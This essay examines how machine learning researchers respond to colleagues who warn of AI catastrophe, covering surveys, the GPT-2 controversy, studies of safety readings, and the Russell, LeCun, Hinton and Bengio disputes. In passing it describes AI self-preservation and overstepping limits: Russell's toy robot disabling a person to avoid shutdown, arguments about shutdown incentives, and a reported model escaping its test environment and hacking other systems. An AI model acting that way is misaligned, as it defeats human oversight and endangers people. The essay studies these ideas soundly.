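Researchers' beliefs are only indirect evidence of what they approve of. Their papers are somewhat better evidence, since authors write to please reviewers. In a 2022 study, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML and recorded the values that the papers' authors appealed to. These authors mostly praised their work for qualities such as performance, generality and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

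This suggests that authors gained nothing by discussing harm, which is a weaker claim than saying they were forbidden to. There is no obvious reason to discuss human extinction in a paper about training networks slightly faster. The papers also dated from before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. After that, an author who ignored possible harms was going against the conference's instructions.

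An older taboo, against speculating about machines as clever as people, probably matters more. AI has gone through several "winters", in which funding collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. In 2005 the journalist John Markoff wrote in The New York Times that, at the low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they feared looking like wild-eyed dreamers. A young researcher in those years risked her reputation by speculating about such machines, whether she expected them to cure cancer or cause a catastrophe.

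Researchers still remember the AI winters. In the 2022 survey, 30% expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62% expected this within thirty. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5.1% named hype as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 3.4% who named existential risk.

A claim that AI might kill everyone implies that AI will become astonishingly powerful, so colleagues who don't believe in AGI may hear it as more hype. Among those who didn't think AGI was inevitable, 10% worried most about hype, compared with 2% of those who did. The objections in Field's survey are similar. Two respondents criticised the reasoning in the passage they had been given, rather than its pessimism: one complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and the other that it offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

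A norm about evidence should apply to promises as much as to warnings. If colleagues resent a researcher who predicts extinction by 2030 but applaud one who predicts a cure for all diseases by 2030, then their norm is really optimism. Nobody seems to have tested this, though the experiment would be easy.

By the end of 2025, a researcher could talk about catastrophe at the field's main conference without standing out. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* summarises a report by the journalist Alex Reisner from that year's NeurIPS in San Diego, where many attendees had AI doom on their minds. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in a keynote that researchers were having the wrong nightmares and should pay more attention to present harms such as chatbot addiction. An audience member objected that people already knew about those harms. Tufekci replied that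 the discussions she kept seeing were about "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

One journalist's impressions, retold by another, are weak evidence about a conference with thousands of participants. Reisner was also critical of the doom talk, and may have noticed it more for that reason. But it would be odd for an invited speaker to complain that the field talks too much about doom if its members weren't allowed to mention it.

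### GPT-2 and the norm of openness

The norm of openness is easier to identify, because researchers have argued about it in public. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text in fairly convincing prose. Researchers normally released such models so that others could test and build on them. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

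Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the results. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University mocked the alarm in a blog post called *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. In the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang asked OpenAI to release the model, arguing that people had learned to distrust photographs because Photoshop was widely available, and could learn to distrust text in the same way. Others defended OpenAI, saying the field ought to practise caution before it built something that needed it.

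OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had built and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI both gave a warning and withheld a model, so it is hard to tell which caused the offence. Anandkumar objected to both. If OpenAI had published the full model with the same warning, researchers would have had no complaint about reproducing the results. They would still have complained about hype, perhaps more strongly, since anyone could have seen that GPT-2 was fairly harmless. If OpenAI had withheld the model for an ordinary commercial reason, researchers would have grumbled, but companies kept plenty of models to themselves in 2019 without causing a scandal. The combination seems to have been especially irritating because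 OpenAI was asking people to believe in a danger while denying them the means to check it.

The norm of openness had exceptions even then. In Michael and colleagues' survey three years later, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily use for harm. Researchers also accept limits on openness for mundane reasons. In the same survey, 63% thought that keeping authors anonymous during peer review justified restricting how they share their unpublished papers. So most of the field could approve of withholding a model in principle and still object to OpenAI's decision if they thought this model wasn't dangerous.

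### Do calls for restraint offend more than warnings?

Researchers who agree to a call for restraint have to give something up, such as a paper, a product or the next large model, rather than just believe a warning. You would therefore expect calls for restraint to be less popular than warnings, and the older survey results are roughly consistent with that. Field found 77% support for being concerned about catastrophic risks, but in 2022 only 41% of NLP researchers thought that governments should regulate the development and use of NLP systems. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, according to Tech Brew, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. Different people answered different questions in these surveys, so the gap between support for concern and support for restraint could be larger or smaller than it looks.

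It may also have closed since then. Sandle's report puts support for slowing or stopping at over half. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow progress. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. With chief scientists among the signatories, junior colleagues can be fairly confident that signing won't end their careers.

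The statement's wording probably helped it gather signatures. It opens with the hope that AI could create a dramatically better future, and it asks for the ability to slow down without saying that anyone should slow down now. Because it is about the whole frontier, signatories don't have to accuse colleagues of doing wrong by continuing their current work. Someone who demanded that her own laboratory cancel its next model would be asking for much more, and the statement's 1,171 signatures don't show that her request would be well received.

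Most researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source, although the survey didn't define the term. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of the 25 leading researchers expected companies and governments to increasingly reserve the systems that are best at coding and research for internal use. Their most common worries included the concentration of power and progress accelerating in secret. Critics in 2019 had accused OpenAI of exaggerating how dangerous its model was, whereas the researchers interviewed in 2025 assumed the systems would be powerful and worried about who would control them.

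A researcher who asks the field to go slower probably risks less backlash than one who asks it to keep secrets. The risk is greatest if she announces a danger but refuses to share the evidence, since this offends both people who value openness and people who suspect hype. She may sometimes have to withhold evidence, for instance if it amounts to instructions for causing harm, but she could limit the backlash by letting a few respected outsiders check it.

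### Where the optimist is the deviant

People mostly pick up norms from those they work with, so norms can vary within machine learning, which the discussion above treats as one group. At some AI companies, fear of catastrophe is now ordinary. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) covers an employee who gave that estimate publicly. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, the head of its alignment science team posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that senior people sound calmer in the press than among colleagues.

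In a team like this, the deviant is the engineer who says that the risk of extinction is nonsense. If the black sheep effect applies, her teammates will judge her more harshly than they would judge a university professor who said the same. They expect professors to be sceptical, and a professor's scepticism doesn't suggest that the people training the model are careless. Being careful is also important to how the team sees itself, because its members believe that they are building something dangerous and that careful people should be the ones to build it.

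The intergroup sensitivity effect suggests the opposite, that her teammates should be more receptive to her than to the professor when she says the company's fears are overblown. There doesn't seem to be any direct evidence on how such companies treat their optimists.

This picture also doesn't describe the whole industry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI, and Field's 14 industry respondents were the most likely of the three groups to call catastrophic risks overstated. But "firms" could include banks and makers of farm machinery. In the 2025 interviews, which treated researchers at the leading AI companies as a separate group, academics were more sceptical than those researchers, at least about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Concern may be far from universal even at the leading companies,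 which together employ many thousands of people, most of whom did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

A norm of concern also doesn't protect everyone who acts on it. Companies like these presumably expect their staff to worry about catastrophe and keep working anyway. An engineer who says there is a 10% chance of disaster conforms if she goes back to training the model, but breaks a norm if she refuses to continue, even though she and her teammates agree about the risk.

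## Do machine learning researchers give more weight to warnings from colleagues?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which machine learning researchers read the same warning about AI, attributed to either a colleague or an outsider. The closest evidence is a pilot study of introductory readings, a set of interviews, and one small randomised experiment that varied both the text and the author. All of it is weak on this question, but it gives some idea of what researchers dislike in a warning.

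### Eight introductions to AI safety

Vael Gates, whose interviews Field used to write survey questions, was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University in 2022. Gates and a colleague ran a pilot study in which randomly chosen authors from three leading machine learning conferences read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gave this order:

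| Place | Author | Author's background | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning professor | Blog posts on how AI changes in kind as it grows |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Postdoc, not a machine learning specialist | Talk on AI risk and what researchers think of it |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Language-processing professor | Essay urging colleagues to take safety seriously |
| 4 | John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Replies to common arguments about alignment |
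| 5 | Stuart Russell | AI professor and textbook author | Short essay on machines with the wrong goals |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Former OpenAI researcher | Talk on current alignment research |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a grant-making foundation | Essay on why alignment could be hard |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at the same foundation | Talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI |

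Some of these places are close to ties, including second and third, and fourth and fifth.

In written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted evidence instead of speculation. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and the colleague concluded that researchers prefer technical material aimed at a machine learning audience, which was usually written by other machine learning researchers.

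The intergroup sensitivity effect predicts the request to hear from AI researchers, but the ranking is only weak evidence for the effect. The three authors from outside AI research came second, seventh and eighth, so their places add up to 17. Of the 56 possible sets of three places among eight, 11 have a sum at least that high, so a random ranking would do this about one time in five.

A bigger problem is that the texts differed in content as well as authorship. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, while Carlsmith argues directly that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Participants may have preferred Steinhardt because he is a machine learning professor, because he writes more technically, or because he told them nothing very alarming. The agreement ratings are especially hard to interpret, since it is easier to agree with a mild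 claim than an extreme one. Gates and the colleague also didn't ask participants how much each reading had changed their minds, and people can like a text without being persuaded by it.

Two of the authors don't fit the idea that researchers simply prefer insiders. Gates (2022), an outsider, gave the talk that came second, and spent most of its first 23 minutes arguing fairly directly that advanced AI could kill everyone. The rest of the talk covered the opinions of other conference authors, and hearing their colleagues' views at second hand may have helped persuade participants. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, but Gates doubted that this made much difference, because people seemed happy to criticise the materials.

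But Christiano came sixth, even though he helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback. His talk may have been hard to follow for people new to the subject. Or participants may have thought of him as a safety specialist rather than one of their own, in which case we can learn little from his low ranking about how they treat colleagues.

The order of the readings is another complication. Each participant read all eight in an order the researchers specified. Someone who first reads a sober technical essay on the subject may then be more patient with a philosopher's essay, or more bored by it. Randomizing the order for each participant would have dealt with this.

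A reader of the results suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, so that a well-known machine learning researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. The reader suspected that people call an argument "speculative" when they don't respect its author and "insightful" when they do. Gates agreed that status seemed important but said they probably wouldn't have the time, money or access to researchers to test it.

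### What 97 researchers said to an outsider

Earlier in 2022, Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through papers at NeurIPS and ICML, and the other five through informal recommendations. In the invitation, Gates offered payment and asked about AI in general, but didn't mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who were already worried about them.

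Gates later recalled that the response rate among the conference authors was usually below 5%, and thought that this favoured friendly people who had time to talk or wanted the money. The sample was also young, with 38 doctoral students and a median age of about 30.

Gates debated two arguments with each researcher. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Of the 95 people who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Common objections were that developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that they will test systems before releasing them, and that humans don't share each other's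 goals perfectly either. According to Gates, the researchers were less willing to accept the argument about shutdown. Many were also frustrated with public fears of AI that seemed to come from the *Terminator* films.

These objections are about the arguments and not about Gates. That is mildly encouraging for outsiders, but few people would tell an interviewer that they don't trust the interviewer's expertise.

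Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates was a postdoc from another field and had interviewed each of them for just an hour, which suggests that researchers don't listen only to colleagues.

However, the follow-up question was only whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, not what the effect was. Someone who found the case for worrying weaker than expected could truthfully have answered yes. People who enjoyed the conversation may also have said yes to be kind. And since no machine learning professor conducted the same interviews, we can't tell whether 70% or 30% would have answered yes after talking to a colleague.

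Gates's approach was also unusually gentle, because asking researchers for their opinion of an argument, and paying them for it, doesn't accuse them of anything. In Thürmer and McCrea's experiments, outsiders provoked costly punishment when they criticised the group but not when they made neutral comments. So the interviews may show only that researchers will happily discuss catastrophe with an outsider, not how they would react if the outsider called their work reckless.

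In the interviews, academics at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). Those who rejected them had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a scientist has written. Gates and the analyst Maheen Shermohammed tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some could be flukes. If the link between standing and acceptance is real, it complicates the earlier suggestion that people of higher rank are less forgiving of those who break norms. A laboratory head might find the case for catastrophic risk convincing but still resent a colleague who makes it on television.

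Shermohammed and Gates suggested that a fellow AI researcher with a strong technical background may be the best person to talk to colleagues who doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive. They reasoned that these sceptics tend to point to the technical limits of present systems, so whoever talks to them needs to know how those limits might be overcome. This reasoning depends on expertise, so an outsider who had it could presumably do the job too.

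### Randomly assigned readings and a Harvard talk

Field came closer to an experiment on messengers by randomly assigning each survey participant one of four texts: an excerpt from the same Russell essay that Gates had used, a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Participants then rated how plausible and convincing they found their text.

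Russell's essay did best, and Field suggests that researchers generally receive expert-backed arguments better than alarming scenarios or journalism. But the differences between the readings were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is about 0.84, which is much larger than most of the membership effects described so far. The comparison also still can't separate the effect of the author from that of the text, because Russell writes as a senior AI professor but his essay is also calmer than Aschenbrenner's scenario.

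In a more recent study, an outsider gave the warning in person. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Eighty-nine people estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe before and after the event. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who described their familiarity as "expert level", none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

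The question was about familiarity with arguments for existential risk, so the "experts" might have been philosophers or people who had read a lot about the subject, rather than machine learning researchers. Someone who already knows the arguments has less to learn from another hour of them, whoever is speaking. The result therefore doesn't show that experts resist an outsider. Only two people changed their minds, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence of a downward trend weak. Even a large shift would have shown only what happened after Soares spoke, since no machine learning researcher gave the same talk to a comparable audience.

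Most other experiments on communicating AI risk use members of the public and vary the message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 Americans and Britons headlines about either catastrophic or present risks. Neither study tested whether a warning works better when it comes from an insider.

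Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups held in the summer of 2026. Participants heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the next round, the researchers replaced the three men with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. This worked much better. The script also changed in other ways, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two versions. Still, if machine learning researchers react in the same way, a documented incident could matter more to them than who describes it. The participants in Gates's pilot had asked for evidence as well as for AI researchers.

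### An experiment that would isolate the messenger

The obvious solution is to keep the text the same and change only the name at the top. It could work like this:

1. The experimenters write a one-page warning that either a machine learning researcher or a philosopher could plausibly have written. It avoids "we" and "you", because those words would themselves suggest whether the author belongs to the field.
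2. They send it to authors of machine learning papers, with a random half seeing "a machine learning researcher" as the author and the other half seeing "a philosopher".
3. Participants rate how likely they think it is that the warning is correct.
4. On separate questions, they rate how likeable and well-meaning the author seems, and whether they would invite the author to speak at a workshop.
5. At the end, they say who wrote the text and whether they would count that person as a member of their field.

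The question about belief comes before the question about liking so that participants are less likely to adjust their opinion of the argument to match what they have just said about the author. The workshop question is a rough measure of standing. The final questions check whether participants noticed the name and whether the warning made them stop seeing the researcher as a colleague.

Experimenters might reasonably object to deceiving participants about who wrote a text. They could avoid this by having a researcher and a philosopher write it together and naming only one of them to each participant, which would be incomplete but not false.

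The two authors would still differ in expertise as well as membership. A participant may believe the researcher more because they think researchers know more about AI, as the chemist with no stake in the field might. A third version could name a philosopher who has spent years training large models. If participants believed that philosopher as much as the researcher, expertise would explain the researcher's advantage. If they still believed the researcher more, membership would probably matter in its own right, though some people may see such a philosopher as a colleague.

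This design corresponds to one column of the earlier two-by-two table, so it tests the intergroup sensitivity effect and not the black sheep effect. A researcher deciding whether to speak up would learn more from another version, in which the researcher who gives the warning writes about something uncontroversial instead. The difference in liking between the two versions would roughly estimate how much liking a researcher loses by giving the warning.

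### How many researchers it would take

Each extra version needs more people, and even the simplest experiment needs a lot of them. In Thürmer and colleagues' experiments on arguing with critics, a critic's membership affected agreement by *d* = 0.22, so it would be sensible to plan for an effect of about 0.2. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

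The 1.96 comes from the conventional threshold for statistical significance, which requires the observed difference to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all experiments would fall short through bad luck. The true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of experiments to succeed. The top of the formula comes to about 15.7, which gives these group sizes:

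| True effect (*d*) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.2 | about 390 | about 780 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | about 3,140 |

Gates's pilot had about 28 participants. If Gates had split them into two groups of 14 and given each group a different author's name, the study would have had roughly an 8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, compared with a 5% chance of a significant result if there were no effect. So the pilot couldn't have settled the question even with a perfect design, and a null result would have been almost no evidence against an effect of that size.

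The experiment would need fewer people if each one read two warnings, one attributed to a researcher and one to a philosopher, with the names swapped at random between texts. Each person then serves as their own comparison. If people's ratings of the two texts correlate at 0.5, about 200 participants would be enough. But participants who see a researcher's name on one text and a philosopher's on the next may guess what the experiment is about. They might then give both authors the same rating on purpose, because few scientists would want to admit that they judge arguments by who makes them.

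Recruiting nearly 800 researchers could be hard. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports emailing 8,000 authors from the top three machine learning conferences and offering each a $50 gift card for a ten-minute survey. The final sample was 120 AI experts, or 1.5% of those contacted. At that rate, recruiting enough people for the two-group experiment would take about 52,000 emails, though fewer might be enough if the survey was closed once it reached 120 people. The gift cards would cost about $39,000.

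But AI Impacts achieved a response rate of 15% in its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. At that rate, about 5,200 emails would be enough. The cheapest option may be to add the experiment to the next survey of this kind. AI Impacts already gives different wordings of some questions to different people, so it could vary the author of a short warning in the same way. With as many participants as in 2023, it could run the basic comparison and also test warnings from the philosopher with technical experience and the researcher who avoids controversy.

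A low response rate wouldn't bias the comparison between names, because each participant sees a randomly chosen version, but it would limit whom the result applies to. Researchers who delete emails from strangers may also be less patient with warnings from strangers. If so, the experiment would underestimate how much an outsider's name weakens a warning.

The result most worth looking for is that participants find the warning more credible from the researcher but like the philosopher better. That would mean colleagues listen to the researcher but resent her for the warning. The existing studies couldn't have detected this, because neither measured what people thought of the person who wrote the reading. Gates's pilot measured how much people liked each reading, and Field's survey measured how convincing they found it.

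## How did colleagues treat the senior scientists who warned?

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best substitute is the way colleagues responded to researchers who have already warned of catastrophe. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the most eminent of these researchers, and their critics replied in public, often naming them.

### Telling disagreement from derogation

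A colleague who says that Hinton is wrong about extinction is not treating him as a black sheep, because scientists tell each other that they are wrong all the time. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. In June 2023 he was rude about the idea of an existential threat from AI, but not about the people who held it, when he called it "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

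A reply counts as derogation if it attacks the person, for instance by saying that Hinton warns people to make money, doesn't understand the technology, or has betrayed his field. Lost standing would count too, for instance if colleagues stopped inviting him to speak or stopped writing papers with him. Even then, the black sheep effect would fit only if outsiders who made the same claim were treated less harshly, because a critic who insults everyone who mentions extinction isn't punishing anyone for being a member of the field.

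This test would miss the milder black sheep effect in the earlier invented ratings, which appeared only in comparison with a philosopher who criticised philosophy. No such person took part in these disputes, so they can only suggest whether membership helped or hurt the researcher who gave the warning.

### Stuart Russell and the survey of fellows

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines much cleverer than people could be catastrophic and that work on the problem should begin well in advance. Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it. A common response was to point out who was worried. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) noted that Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking were not AI researchers, then quoted people who were, including Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI.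 Etzioni argued that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy, and that a machine can be very good at solving problems without acting on its own.

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with long records of important work. It had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows (41%) who replied:

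| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that definition 92.5% of the fellows agreed with him. MIT Technology Review ran his article with a headline stating that experts don't think superintelligent AI threatens humanity. He also printed some of the fellows' comments. One anonymous fellow, quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and likened him to Donald Trump. The fellow added that Bostrom's institute existed to find threats to humanity, implying that Bostrom was paid to be alarmed.

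Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken the survey and answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought that experts tended to guess too early. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither Russell nor Bostrom believed his own warnings. The same figures could have supported a headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

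In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic. Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits. Russell and Dafoe answered that a nuclear engineer can study meltdowns without ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

They accused Etzioni of personally attacking Bostrom. In a printed response that November, Etzioni said that he should not have quoted the comparison to Trump and that he had apologised to Bostrom, who had accepted the apology. He also agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that his own survey offered useful data.

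Russell, a computer scientist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, made much the same claim, but Etzioni insulted Bostrom and only misread Russell's survey answer. The survey was anonymous, so he presumably didn't know the answer was Russell's. The intergroup sensitivity effect predicts this difference in treatment. But Bostrom had also written the bestseller that Etzioni's article was about, so he would have been the main target whatever his profession. Etzioni was also as polite to Dafoe, another outsider, as he was to Russell.

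A quarrel with LeCun in 2019 was sharper. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an article arguing that people wrongly expect intelligent machines to want to dominate, because they confuse intelligence with the drive for power. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed on Facebook. Russell answered with a toy example, which is easy to put in symbols:

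1. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and cares about nothing else.
2. A person may switch it off on the way, with probability *p*. If the robot ignores this, its expected reward is 1 − *p*.
3. If it can disable the person first at no cost, its expected reward is 1. It will therefore do so whenever *p* is above zero, without any hatred or instinct for survival.

LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for harming the person, disabling the person yields 1 − *c*, so the robot will leave the person alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. LeCun added that designers could insert further terms whenever a machine misbehaved unexpectedly, and could build a second machine to stop the first. He and Russell disagreed about whether designers would think of the right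 penalties in time. Russell's example shows what happens if they forget one, but LeCun thought that competent people would not forget, or would notice and fix the mistake.

LeCun used "stupid" to describe imaginary engineers, but he complained that Russell had called him stupid in a magazine interview for not understanding the problem. If that's accurate, the personal insult came from the researcher giving the warning. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) reports that LeCun said elsewhere in the debate that, until someone had the beginnings of a design for such machines, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". That remark dismisses the whole topic but doesn't question Russell's honesty.

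Russell doesn't seem to have lost any standing. The Future of Life Institute says he holds an endowed chair at Berkeley and is a fellow of three scientific associations, including AAAI. But he was already an AAAI fellow when he took Etzioni's survey, so that listing shows only that he has kept the fellowship.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the charge of helping big companies

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak more freely about the technology he had helped to invent. He told a conference that week that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us" (Fortune, 2023). He has estimated that once superintelligence exists, AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity.

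That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists were using the fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the people who give their models away. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) notes that he named no one. Its own list of people who had raised the alarm included Hinton and Bengio as well as company leaders such as Musk and Sam Altman.

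Ng's charge concerns motive, so it would be derogation if he had aimed it at Hinton. Hinton replied as though it might apply to him, saying that his leaving Google to speak about the threat did not fit the theory of a corporate conspiracy. It is hard to accuse someone of self-interest when he has given something up, as with the convicted criminal who called for stronger courts.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, sided with Ng. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to put AI research "under lock and key". He argued that rules meant to prevent extinction would end up banning open research and leave a few firms in control of AI. By saying "inadvertently", LeCun cleared the two men of bad faith, although he made them sound naive about politics.

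He was less generous to technology executives. In comments that VentureBeat collected, he said he hadn't accused anyone of lying and thought some of these leaders were genuinely worried. But he thought they exaggerated the danger and had "an unwarranted superiority complex", which led them to believe that they, but not the public, could be trusted with AI. In the same few days, Ng posted a picture of himself at Hinton's retirement party. LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio as a reminder that people can disagree about important things and stay good friends.

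Only a year earlier, Hinton and LeCun had both defended their field against critics who said that deep learning, the kind of AI they had pioneered, had stalled. When Hinton changed his mind, LeCun could therefore easily have accused him of disloyalty, but he didn't, at least in these exchanges.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, was harsher in October 2026. In an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he said that Hinton was in "the land of science fiction" and had never created a company offering real services to real people. By bringing up companies, Jordan questioned Hinton's competence to judge the subject, which counts as derogation. The complaint is an odd one to make about a scientist, since few professors have run such a company. According to Fortune, Hinton did once own a company, which he sold to Google, but Jordan was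 talking about serving the public.

Jordan also finds none of the steps in Hinton's argument credible. As Jordan describes it, Hinton thinks that we have worked out how the brain learns, that we can reproduce this in silicon, and that many copies could pool what they learn until they far surpass us.

Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, gives a more sympathetic account of Hinton's reasoning. People can pass each other about 39 bits a second by talking, whereas computers can copy what they have learned directly. At 39 bits a second, reading aloud a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, would take about 13,000 years. So if machines ever learn by principles as good as ours, they should soon overtake us. This argument does not show that anyone has found those principles, and Jordan attacks that step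 first.

Hinton's career since 2023 doesn't look like that of an outcast. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and in 2025 he, Bengio and LeCun shared another award, according to LeCun and Manyika. In September 2026 he addressed a briefing for US senators (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). But the Nobel was for decades-old work, and neither physicists nor senators are his colleagues in machine learning.

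In October 2023, 22 other academics and experts joined Hinton and Bengio on a paper proposing that companies and governments devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. This is some evidence that colleagues didn't treat the two as black sheep, since people who fear for their own reputations avoid putting their names beside a black sheep's. But some of the co-authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, came from outside machine learning.

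### Yoshua Bengio on changing his mind

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote his essay in 2023 partly to correct a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies saying that. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally hard for insiders who had built their careers and identities around doing something good for humanity.

Yoshua Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the most respected people in AI. He followed its reasoning but still assumed that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. ChatGPT did more to change his mind than the book had. When it came out, he first looked for its mistakes, but over the next month or two it impressed him more and more, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then signed an open letter calling for caution about systems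 more powerful than GPT-4.

Bengio asks why colleagues who are rational and share humane values "disagree strongly" about the danger. Part of his answer is that people want to think of themselves as good, so it hurts to consider that their work might be destructive, and they reach for reassuring arguments. He told Time that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. Similarly, in research on moral rebels, people resented a refusal because it reflected badly on their own conduct.

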